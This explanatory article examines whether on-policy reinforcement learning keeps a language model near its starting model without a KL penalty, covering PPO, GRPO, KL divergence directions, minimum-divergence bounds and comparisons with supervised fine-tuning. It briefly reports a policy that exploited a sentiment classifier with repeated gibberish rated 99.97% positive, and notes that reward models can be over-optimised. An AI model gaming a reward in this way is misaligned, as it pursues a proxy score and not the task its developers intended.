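# Does on-policy reinforcement learning keep a language model close to its starting point without a KL penalty?

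## What do "on-policy", "KL penalty" and "close to the reference model" mean?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own attempts. The model generates several responses to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded responses more probable. Developers use RL after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus, to make models follow instructions, keep to a style, or solve mathematics and programming problems. An optimiser guided only by reward can also push a model into strange text that scores well. For years developers guarded against this by adding a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs drift from those of the starting model. Since 2025 many training recipes have left the penalty out, which raises the question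 of what, if anything, keeps the trained model near its starting point.

### A language model as a policy

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt x, written π(y|x). RL researchers call this distribution over responses a policy. The reference model, π0, is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before RL began.

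As an example for the later arithmetic, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The starting model π0 gives probability 0.5 to answer A and 0.1 to answer B, which are both correct, and 0.4 to answer C, which is wrong. It therefore succeeds 60% of the time.

Developers can improve it in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of a fixed set of given responses, while policy-gradient training, the usual form of RL for language models, works on responses that the model generates during training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses (the quantities that training tries to lower) side by side:

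SFT: L = −E[ log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from the given responses

Policy gradient: L = −E[ A(x,y) · log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from π itself

SFT and the policy gradient both use the same log-probability. In SFT, the responses come from people or another model, stay fixed while the policy changes, and all have weight one. In the policy gradient, the current model generates the responses, which is what "on-policy" means, and each response is weighted by its advantage A, which is its reward relative to the other responses to the same prompt. A response that scores below average has a negative advantage, so training lowers its probability.

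Suppose a correct answer in the example earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The average reward is 0.6, so A and B each have an advantage of +0.4 and C has −0.6. If the policy has one freely adjustable score per answer, the average update to the scores of A, B and C is proportional to +0.20, +0.04 and −0.24. A's update is five times B's because the model generates A five times as often. Now suppose the SFT data comes from an annotator who always uses method B. The SFT update is −0.5, +0.9 and −0.4. It lowers the probability of A, a correct answer that the model already favoured, only because the dataset does not contain it.

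The source of the data matters more here than the name of the loss. If a developer samples answers from the starting model, discards the wrong ones and runs SFT on the rest, the update is +0.33, +0.07 and −0.40, which is in exactly the same direction as the policy gradient.

### REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training after pretraining, derives three common policy-gradient algorithms from the same formula. The simplest, REINFORCE, samples a response, subtracts a baseline such as the average reward from the response's reward, and changes the weights so that the response's log-probability moves in proportion to the difference. The baseline reduces noise in the updates without changing their average.

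Proximal policy optimization (PPO) commonly takes one to four gradient steps on each batch of responses. After the first step, the model differs slightly from π_old, the model that generated the batch, so any later steps are slightly off-policy. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each term by the ratio π/π_old, and it clips that ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Once the ratio for a token with a positive advantage rises above the upper limit, that token's term in the objective becomes constant and stops contributing to the update. The same happens when the ratio for a token with a negative advantage falls below the lower limit. PPO also trains a second network to predict the remaining reward, and uses this prediction as its baseline.

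Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from DeepSeek, does not use the second network. It generates a group of responses to one prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If six of ten responses are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, and its standard form also includes a KL penalty in the loss.

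Clipping restrains the policy relative to π_old, while the KL penalty restrains it relative to the reference model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on RL with random rewards, notes that the reference is usually frozen while π_old is refreshed during training. With ε = 0.2, clipping lets a token's probability grow by roughly a fifth per batch, so 38 such batches in a row would multiply it by about a thousand. Clipping therefore slows the policy down but doesn't limit how far it can eventually move from π0. If the optimiser takes only one step on each fresh batch, the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect.

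### Why developers added the penalty

The explicit penalty entered language-model training for a reason that had little to do with forgetting. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to choose the best of four texts, trained a reward model to predict the choices, and then ran PPO on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, against the reward model's score r. Following earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, they replaced the score with

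R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ]

The second term, averaged over the policy's own responses, is β·KL(π‖π0), where β sets how much reward the policy loses for a given amount of drift. Ziegler and colleagues gave several purposes for this term. It acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied outputs. It also keeps the policy in the region where r is valid, since a reward model fitted to ordinary text is unreliable on text unlike any it has seen. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task, because the human labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and relevant.

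They also trained a policy without the KL penalty, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. The policy answered quite different story openings with the same string of disconnected words, and the classifier rated the output 99.97% positive. With only an entropy bonus, which rewards variety, the text was still gibberish. The policy needed something to keep its output close to natural language, which the entropy bonus did not do.

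*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) kept the same formula for summaries of Reddit posts, with the supervised model as π0. It gave two of the same reasons for it, the entropy bonus and the limited range of the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, applied the penalty at each token to reduce over-optimization, where a reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this reason.

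All of these arguments assume that the reward comes from a learned model, which can be wrong. They are much weaker when the reward is verifiable, meaning that it comes from a checker that, for example, compares the output with a known answer, though checkers can have loopholes too. Lambert reports that the penalty has become less common with the move to verifiable rewards and that many recipes for training reasoning models turn it off.

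A reported β does not fix the distance from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a target KL. The effect of β also depends on whether a recipe puts the penalty in the reward or in the loss. For penalties in the loss, *Probe with Participation Trophies* cautions that differentiating the log-ratio on fixed sampled tokens does not generally give the gradient of the KL. The term log π0 does not depend on the weights in training, and the gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so on fresh samples this loss term exerts no average pull towards π0, whatever the value of β.

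### Measuring the distance between outputs

KL divergence compares two distributions by averaging the logarithm of their ratio. It is not symmetric. Reverse KL, KL(π‖π0), is the direction used in the usual penalty and averages over the trained model's responses, while forward KL, KL(π0‖π), averages over the reference model's. Suppose RL moves the three-answer policy from (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), raising its success rate from 60% to 90%.

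| Answer | Correct | π0 | π | log(π/π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.47 |
| B | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | no | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 |

Reverse KL is 0.8 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 × 1.39, or about 0.24 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Forward KL is −0.5 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 1.39, or about 0.32 nats. In practice there are too many possible responses to sum over, so training code samples some from the policy and averages their log-ratios. A single log-ratio can be negative, as it is for answer C, but the true average never is.

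The two directions give similar values in this case, but they can differ greatly. If training removes answer C and leaves (0.9, 0.1, 0), reverse KL is only 0.53 nats but forward KL is infinite, because the reference model often gives an answer that the trained model never gives. Suppose instead that the trained model gives 10% of its probability to a new answer D, which had a one-in-a-million chance under π0, and keeps the others in their old proportions. Reverse KL is then about 1.06 nats and forward KL only 0.11. Reverse KL is sensitive to new behaviour and forward KL to the loss of old behaviour. The names also vary between papers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses "forward" for KL(π‖π0), which Lambert and most writers on RL for language models call reverse, so the formula is a safer guide than the label.

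Whether KL is measured per token or per response matters as much as its direction. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so KL per response tends to grow with length. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats per response when training GPT-2 on their sentiment task, or about 0.4 nats per token for responses of up to 24 tokens. A reasoning model that drifts by 0.01 nats per token accumulates 50 nats over a response of 5,000 tokens. Its KL per token is about one-fortieth of the GPT-2 model's, but its KL per response is five times as large. Both measures are valid, but a per-token figure can't be meaningfully compared with a per-response one.

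### Outputs, weights and abilities

KL measures how close a model's outputs are to the base model's, but only on the prompts used to compute the average. Researchers also measure how close the weights are, for instance by the total size of the changes or the share of weights that stay the same, and how well the model keeps its abilities, meaning its accuracy on tasks outside the training. People use "close to the base model" for any of these, and a model that is close by one measure may not be close by another.

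The size of a change to a model's weights doesn't determine how much its outputs change. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes many of the stored weights but leaves every output the same. But changing a few weights near the output can alter the probabilities of every response.

Low average KL does not guarantee retention either. Suppose a model's probability of answering a certain kind of question correctly falls from 0.9 to 0.1, with the rest going to a single wrong answer. If such questions make up 1% of the prompts and nothing else has changed, reverse KL over all prompts is only about 0.02 nats, even though the model has lost a skill. Conversely, a model that now opens every response with a new stock phrase may show a large KL without having lost any skill. InstructGPT was trained with the per-token KL penalty, but Ouyang and colleagues still mixed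 pretraining text into the RL updates, which Lambert explains as a repair for lower scores on public language benchmarks.

These measures may correlate. Shenfeld and colleagues trained small image classifiers on a digit task and tested how well several measures predicted the loss of accuracy on an older task. Forward KL on the new task explained 96% of the variance and reverse KL 93%, compared with 34% to 58% for three measures of weight change. Some large weight changes did no harm, and some small ones came with forgetting. This result comes from one toy network, but it is reason enough not to treat weight change as a proxy for lost abilities.

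### What remains when β is zero

With β = 0, the objective is just the expected reward, which does not involve π0. In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives A and one that always gives B both earn the maximum, even though the first is 0.69 nats from π0 in reverse KL and the second is 2.30 nats away.

If RL without a penalty ends up near π0, the cause must lie in how training proceeds. The run starts at π0. The model trains on its own samples, so an answer it never generates gets no direct reinforcement. The learning rate and clipping keep each step small. The run also stops after a finite number of steps, often well before the policy has stopped changing. If the model is close only because training was short, it should keep drifting as training continues. If on-policy sampling keeps the model close, it should end up nearer to π0 than an SFT model that reaches the same success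 rate.

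## How far do models trained without a penalty move in practice?

Three open recipes for training reasoning models, all released in March 2025, set the KL coefficient β to 0. Their developers gave several reasons for removing the penalty, but none was that the model would stay near its starting point anyway.

### Why developers removed the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes an RL system that raised Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, from near 0% to 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The reward is +1 for an answer equivalent to the known one and −1 otherwise. According to the paper, RL from human feedback aims to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model, but a model learning long chains of reasoning can diverge significantly, so a KL penalty is unnecessary.

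Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a rule-based checker removes one reason for the KL penalty, the concern that a learned reward model is reliable only over a limited range of outputs. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs during training, and they thought it might improve results.

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model using PPO, with and without a KL term in the loss and in the reward. The model trained without either term had the best average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks and a set of science questions, and its responses grew longer. Both forms of the penalty slowed training. If the policy had stayed close to its starting point, π0, without a penalty, the penalty would have been close to zero and should have made little difference.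 The slowdown suggests that the reward was moving the model further from π0 than the penalty allowed, although a noisy penalty could also slow training.

Clipping doesn't restrain the policy in this recipe either. The recipe sets ε to 0.2, but this has no effect because the policy takes exactly one optimiser step on each batch of responses. Hu and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model this way for 1,200 steps, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for most of the run. *DAPO* uses the same learning rate but takes 16 gradient steps on each set of responses, so clipping does affect its updates.

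Other developers kept the penalty. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a recipe from the same month, retains it in the GRPO objective.

### How the distance grows during a run

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that the reverse KL per token, which they call "forward", rose steadily during a DAPO run without a penalty. They took this as evidence of an implicit restraint because the KL did not grow out of control. But it showed no sign of levelling off, so a longer run might well have ended further from the starting model. Their main DAPO experiments lasted between 150 and 320 steps.

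Their theoretical argument for the restraint covers only a single update. If clipping holds every token's probability ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the KL per response between the policies before and after the update is at most

T · max( −log(1 − ε), log(1 + ε) )

where T is the average response length. With ε = 0.2, the limit is about 0.22 nats per token, or 1,100 nats for a response of 5,000 tokens. For small steps the bound tightens to the order of ε², roughly 0.02 nats per token. The assumption is also stronger than what clipping guarantees, because updates driven by other tokens can still push a clipped token's ratio further.

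Two runs with the same limit on each update can end up at very different distances from the starting point, depending on whether their updates point in the same direction. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the output distribution responds to a change in each direction. Doubling the change therefore quadruples the KL. Suppose each update alone moves the policy by a millionth of a nat per token. If F stays roughly constant, 300 such updates in the same direction move it by 0.09 nats per token, while 300 in unrelated directions move it by only about 0.0003.

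A model's movement slows during a run partly because of the reward. When every response in a GRPO group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *DAPO* reports that the number of such prompts keeps growing during training. Its recipe discards them, along with prompts on which every response is wrong, and samples others until the batch is full. This keeps the updates from shrinking as the model improves, but it also removes something that would naturally slow the model's movement.

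A small KL can also mean that the model has learned little. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues let only half the weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model change, choosing those that were largest in a low-rank approximation of each weight matrix. The KL from π0 rose more slowly than in ordinary training, but after 320 steps accuracy averaged 53.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.4% when all the weights could change.

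The prompt format also affects the measurement. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when they gave it the bare question, and 0.0% when they wrapped the question in the template that DeepSeek had used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model made by applying RL directly to a base model. The template is part of the prompt, so changing it changes the starting policy π0 even though the weights stay the same. An RL run that begins with the ill-fitting template has to move the policy some way just to recover what the model could already do without it, and a KL measured under that template includes this movement.

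### Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning

The most detailed comparison of output changes comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics questions, using either RL or SFT. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers. For SFT, they used solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B and kept only those with the right final answer. They trained one SFT model on solutions from Qwen3-32B's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and another on solutions from its ordinary mode. The table compares the RL model with the SFT model trained on ordinary-mode solutions.

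| Change from the base model | Prompts | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.084 | 0.372 |
| KL divergence | IFEval (following instructions) | 0.019 | 0.283 |
| Mean shift in token rank | Reasoning and non-reasoning | 0.98 | 10.6 |
| Shift in hidden states | Mathematics | 8.5 | 21.4 |
| Shift in hidden states | Non-reasoning | 36.9 | 113.7 |

The SFT model's KL is about four times the RL model's on mathematics and about 15 times on IFEval, which tests a skill neither model was trained on. The RL model's KL on IFEval is less than a quarter of its KL on mathematics, while the SFT model's is about three-quarters, so the SFT model's changes extend much further beyond the training task. The RL model also learned more, scoring 87.8% on MATH-500 against the SFT model's 77.2%, so weaker training does not explain its smaller KL.

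Huan and colleagues report these KL values without a unit or a direction, so the ratios between them are safer to use than the values themselves. If 0.084 is in nats per token, it adds up to 84 nats over a 1,000-token response. They also describe their RL run as a standard GRPO setup, which would normally include a KL penalty. Their comparison is good evidence that RL with GRPO can change outputs less than SFT on a teacher's solutions, but it can't show that a model stays close to its starting point without the penalty.

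To measure the shift in token rank, they had the trained model generate a response and then checked where the base model ranked each token among its candidates for that position. On an algebra puzzle, 15 tokens in the RL model's response had shifted in rank, compared with 390 in the SFT model's. On a request for a resignation email, the counts were 14 and 158. Most of the RL model's shifted tokens suited the task, such as "define" and "add" in the puzzle and the double angle brackets that the email prompt asked for. The SFT model's shifted tokens in the email included "Hmm" and many repetitions of "Wait". A longer response has more tokens that can shift, so these counts exaggerate any difference in rate, but the averages in the table also show a wide gap.

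Rank shift misses an important kind of change, in which the policy only becomes more certain of the base model's first choices. Suppose the base model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and training changes them to 0.99 and 0.01. The rank shift is zero because the order is the same, but the reverse KL is 0.46 nats.

The last two rows of the table concern hidden states, the vectors that a model computes at each layer. Huan and colleagues projected them onto two principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and measured how far their centre moved. RL moved it least on every group of tasks. However, a small shift does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. On non-reasoning tasks, the SFT model trained on "thinking" solutions shifted almost as little as the RL model (38.2 versus 36.9), but its accuracy fell well below the base model's while the RL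 model's rose.

Shenfeld and colleagues' representation test is more directly relevant to penalty-free training, because they set β to zero and compared RL and SFT models with similar accuracy on the new task. They passed random Wikipedia paragraphs, unrelated to the training tasks, through the base model and each trained model. For each model they computed K = XXᵀ, where each row of X is the model's vector for one paragraph, so each entry of K is the similarity between two paragraphs. They then compared the centred matrices using CKNNA, which counts only pairs of paragraphs that are near neighbours in both models. A score of 1 means this local structure is the same.

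The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. The language-model experiments used RL learning rates 10 to 50 times the one in DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, so an unusually low learning rate does not explain the RL model's score. Training lasted only one pass through the data, so the result does not show what happens in a long run. CKNNA also cannot detect a rotation of all of a model's vectors together, because that leaves K unchanged. The test measures how the model represents text it reads, not the probabilities of the text it writes. Despite these limits, this result is the clearest evidence here that RL can teach a task without a penalty and leave the model's internal organisation largely intact.

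### Entropy collapse and changes in the reasoning text

Several reports describe RL-trained models whose outputs changed in ways that developers noticed or disliked. In most of these cases, the evidence points to a cause other than the missing KL penalty or doesn't settle whether the missing penalty was responsible.

*DAPO* reports that in early experiments with ordinary PPO and GRPO, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell quickly. For some prompts, the sampled responses became nearly identical. The paper attributes this to the upper clipping limit. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops its contribution to the update, while a token at 0.9 has a nominal limit of 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability. Likely tokens can therefore become almost certain while unlikely ones barely gain. Raising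 the upper limit to 0.28 kept the entropy higher and lifted the AIME score from 36% to 38%. This fix did not require a KL penalty. The paper's formula for GRPO includes the penalty, so removing it can't explain the collapse in these runs.

A collapse in entropy is also different from a large distance from π0. Reverse KL can be written as

KL(π‖π0) = −H(π) − E[ log π0(y) ], with y drawn from π

where H(π) is the policy's entropy. Losing entropy raises the first term, but the second stays small if the surviving responses were already likely under π0. In the two-token example, entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.06 nats. Reverse KL is 0.46 nats, and even a complete collapse onto the first token would raise it only to 0.51. Forward KL is already 1.18 nats and would become infinite. A policy can lose nearly all its variety and still look fairly close by the measure that the usual penalty controls.

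Growth in response length is better evidence that removing the penalty matters. In one Open-Reasoner-Zero run without a penalty, the reward, the average response length and the length of correct responses containing phrases such as "wait" or "recheck" all began to rise faster around step 680. In the separate comparison at 7 billion parameters, response length grew less in models trained with a penalty, so removing the penalty does seem to have allowed a larger change. Hu and colleagues measured this change by length and accuracy and did not report the KL from the base model.

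Part of the growth comes instead from GRPO dividing each response's loss by its length. Each token in a wrong response of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the downward push it would get in a wrong response of 1,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues showed that this bias favours long wrong answers. Keeping β at zero, they removed this division and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, and the model stopped producing ever longer incorrect responses.

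The same averaging may explain some of the strange text. *DAPO* reports that very long samples often contained gibberish and repeated words, and that averaging the loss within each response did too little to discourage them. Entropy and response length then rose in a way the paper describes as unhealthy. Giving every token in the batch equal weight made training more stable, again without a KL penalty. Entropy rose in this case but collapsed in the earlier problem, so neither a rise nor a fall is a reliable sign of drift from π0.

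Some unusual reasoning text was present before RL began. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, and found "Aha" and "wait" among its responses, as well as one instance of "awkward silence". R1-Zero's responses contained self-reflection more often, but the ones that did were not necessarily more accurate. RL can make an existing behavior more common without moving the model far from its starting point. If a phrase appears in 10% of responses and RL raises that to 50%, with nothing else changed, the reverse KL is only about 0.5 nats per response.

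DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with a KL penalty, a choice Hu and colleagues contrast with their own recipe, yet it still mixed languages within its reasoning. The mixing is sometimes cited as a sign of what unconstrained RL does, but it happened despite the penalty. A change that readers would notice at once can have little effect on the average KL per token. Suppose the base model has a 1% chance of switching language at some point in a response, and RL makes the switch certain. If the text after the switch is what the base model would have written in the new language, the change adds about 4.6 nats to the total KL, or less than 0.001 nats per token over a response of 5,000 tokens.

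## How little does a policy have to move to earn more reward?

A policy that succeeds more often than its starting model must have some KL divergence from it. When a checker marks each response right or wrong, the smallest possible divergence depends only on the success rates before and after training. This minimum is usually tiny compared with the divergences researchers measure.

### The closest policy that is always correct

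Take a single prompt, and let p be the probability that π0 answers it correctly. Sampling from π0 and discarding the wrong responses is called rejection sampling, and the responses that survive follow the distribution

π\*(y) = π0(y) / p if y is correct, and 0 if y is wrong

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls π\* the filtered model and proves, as Shenfeld and colleagues also do, that it is the always-correct policy closest to π0 in reverse KL. The proof is short. Let q be any policy that is always correct. Every response that q gives is correct, so π0(y) = p·π\*(y) for each of them, and

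KL(q‖π0) = E[ ln( q(y) / (p·π\*(y)) ) ] = KL(q‖π\*) − ln p, with y drawn from q

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The smallest possible value is therefore −ln p, and only π\* attains it.

In the three-answer example, p is 0.6, so the closest perfect policy is (5/6, 1/6, 0), which is 0.51 nats from π0. Answer A is five times as likely as answer B, as it was under π0. A policy that always gives A is 0.18 nats farther from π0, and one that always gives B is 1.79 nats farther, giving the earlier totals of 0.69 and 2.30 nats.

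### The cost of partial success

Training rarely produces a perfect policy. For a policy q that succeeds with probability s, the divergence splits into three parts:

KL(q‖π0) = [ s·ln(s/p) + (1−s)·ln((1−s)/(1−p)) ] + s·K₁ + (1−s)·K₀

K₁ is the KL divergence between the two policies when both are restricted to correct responses, and K₀ is the same for wrong responses. Both are zero if q keeps the relative probabilities that π0 gave to the responses within each group. The total divergence then equals the bracketed part, which is the smallest possible for a policy with success rate s. Dymetman derives the same formula for this minimum.

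| Starting success rate p | Floor for 90% success (nats) | Floor for 100% success (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.000001 | 12.1 | 13.8 |

The closest policy that raises the success rate from 40% to 90% multiplies the probability of every correct response by 2.25 and divides that of every wrong one by 6. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.9 × ln 2.25 − 0.1 × ln 6, or about 0.55 nats for the whole response, however long it is. Over 5,000 tokens, that averages about 0.0001 nats per token. Starting from 1%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 90 − 0.1 × ln 9.9, or about 3.8 nats. The divergence grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the starting success rate, so even very rare successes can become common with a fairly small change in the policy.

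These figures apply to one prompt at a time, and a policy may have to move further than its average success rate across prompts suggests. If π0 succeeds 50% of the time on every prompt, reaching 100% requires a KL divergence from π0 of at least 0.69 nats per response. If π0 succeeds 99% of the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the other half, its average success rate is still 50%, but reaching 100% requires at least 2.3 nats per response on average.

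Real training seems to move models much further than necessary. Raising a success rate from one in a million to 90% requires a move of only about 12 nats. Huan and colleagues' RL model moved 84 nats per 1,000 tokens on mathematics, if their figure is in nats per token. An RL model can therefore stay closer to the base model than an SFT model does and still be further from it than other policies with the same accuracy.

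### Where the change falls within a response

A language model chooses tokens one at a time, so the closest perfect policy must also be a rule for choosing tokens. Bayes' rule gives it:

π\*(token | text so far) = π0(token | text so far) × V(text with the token) / V(text so far)

V is the probability that the starting policy, π0, would reach a correct answer if it continued from a given point in its response. Suppose π0 begins a problem with either of two methods, equally often, and V is 70% after the first and 10% after the second, so its overall success rate is 40%. The closest policy that always answers correctly chooses the first method with probability 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.4, or 87.5%, and the second with probability 12.5%. Where the choice of token doesn't affect the chance of success, the token probabilities don't change.

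A network may be unable to represent this rule, because the rule requires V at every point in the text. Dymetman gives an example with three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The trained policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one. If all 27 sequences start out equally likely, p is 1/3 and the floor for perfect success is 1.10 nats. But this policy can be perfect only if each middle token goes with a single first token, so it can use at most three of the nine correct sequences. The closest perfect policy of this kind is 2.20 nats away, twice the floor. Large language models are far more flexible, but the floor still assumes that the policy could be any distribution.

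### Learning from another author's responses

SFT usually trains a model toward a different distribution. For their mathematics experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues sampled up to 16 solutions per question from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and kept one with the right final answer. This gave them training solutions for 96% of the questions. They did the same with GPT-4o for science questions.

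If an SFT model perfectly imitated a teacher that is always correct, its distance from π0 would be −ln p plus KL(q‖π\*), where q is now the teacher's distribution. The second term covers every difference between the teacher's correct answers and π0's, such as wording, layout, length and the order of steps. Suppose the teacher's text differs from π0's by 0.2 nats per token, or 200 nats over 1,000 tokens. Becoming always correct accounts for only 0.92 of those nats if π0 already succeeds 40% of the time, and 4.6 if it succeeds 1% of the time.

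Some measurements suggest that 0.2 nats per token is a plausible size. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that a 1.5-billion-parameter model assigned to other models' solutions to some AIME 2024 questions that it could also solve. Its average negative log-probability per token was 0.22 nats on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, from which it had been distilled, and 0.53 nats on solutions by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The difference of about 0.3 nats per token is not a KL divergence, since one model's text may be less predictable than the other's. But it does show that the choice of author can change the log-probability of a long solution by far more than the few nats that correctness requires.

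SFT can avoid this extra distance. If the training responses came from π\*, the target would be the closest perfect policy. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version of this idea on their digit task.

### How much information a reward carries

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, makes a separate argument for small changes, based on the amount of information in the reward. The study examines low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each one. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose width, called the rank, determines how many numbers are trained.

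In a REINFORCE update, the gradient of the log-probability depends on the model and the sampled response, but not on which responses the checker would accept. All new information about the checker therefore comes through the advantage. An advantage with only two possible values carries at most one bit, however long the response is. SFT data contains roughly one bit per token, so a 1,000-token response could supply about 1,000 bits.

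Thinking Machines trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 responses to each. At one bit per response, the run could supply at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 correction has about 3 million trainable parameters, which should be ample for that much information, and RL that trained only this correction matched RL on all the weights. *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training supplied only about 5.3 million bits.

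*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) presents the success of RL as a puzzle for this reason. The KL floor makes that success less puzzling, because a large gain in accuracy may require only a small change in the distribution.

One bit is also the most an outcome can carry on average, and it carries that much only when success and failure are equally likely. At a 1% success rate, the average is 0.08 bits, with each success carrying 6.6 bits and each failure about 0.01. The 6.6 bits equal the 4.6 nats in the table, so learning that a response succeeded carries exactly as much information as it takes to turn π0 into π\*. In *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that collects researchers' comments on the argument, Rishabh Agarwal makes the related point that confirming a very rare solution should change the weights more than confirming a common one.

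The argument limits what an update can reveal about the checker, but the size of the update depends on the learning rate, so the argument does not show that RL keeps a policy close to π0. If a coin flip decided the reward, the reward would carry no information about correctness, but each update would still change the weights. A single bit is also enough to choose between always answering A and always answering B, and those two policies are at very different distances from π0. A rank-1 correction can be large too, because rank limits the directions in which a matrix can change, not how far.

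Thinking Machines adds that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods with a single reward at the end. Susan Zhang's *sft v rl* similarly argues that with rewards for intermediate steps or tokens, the information can grow with the length of the response. A policy that never earns a reward gets no information and learns nothing.

### Answers that the starting model almost never gives

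On-policy training can be practically unable to reach a policy that solves a problem, even when that policy is close to π0 in KL. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the minimum KL needed for 90% success is only 12 nats. But a group of 16 responses has about a 0.0016% chance of containing a success, and GRPO gets no learning signal from a group that is all wrong or all correct.

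A language model gives every token some probability, so no answer is impossible. Wu and colleagues therefore define a model's empirical support as the set of questions that it answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of attempts. The model may still have some chance of answering a question outside this set. After 8,192 failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 0.04%.

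Training can also indirectly make rare answers more common. Suppose a task has five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently. It completes the task once in 100,000 attempts on average. If easier problems teach it to get each step right 90% of the time, it will complete the task about 59% of the time, even if it never completed the whole task during training. Wu and colleagues suggest that better coordination of partly reliable skills may explain some of the gains they observed.

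Such gains can be large. On one of their puzzles, a graph-colouring task, the 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved none of the problems in one attempt and 90% within 4,096 attempts. ProRL, a version of the model that Nvidia researchers trained at length with RL, solved 88% in one attempt. ProRL's training included tasks from the same collection, so this result is not evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar kind of problem.

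### Does RL reduce the range of problems a model can solve?

Researchers dispute whether RL extends a model's abilities, and the main evidence is pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. Dymetman cites Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) among those who found that RL raises pass@1 but can leave pass@k below the base model's when k is large. For example, suppose a base model has a 10% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, and RL raises one chance to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

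Wu and colleagues looked for this pattern question by question. A later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. All eight RL-trained models they examined lost more questions than they gained, though several did so by small margins. Chance alone would tend to produce similar numbers of gains and losses, so it does not easily explain ProRL's ratio of more than three to one. However, ProRL's training included a KL penalty, with periodic resets of the reference model, so the lack of a penalty can't explain its losses.

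Their comparison of DAPO with SFT is closer to the penalty-free case. Both runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the same dataset, and each model had 256 attempts at every question.

| Benchmark | Training | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | DAPO | 138 | 12 | 34 |
| Minerva | SFT | 154 | 28 | 18 |
| OlympiadBench | DAPO | 467 | 25 | 61 |
| OlympiadBench | SFT | 503 | 49 | 25 |

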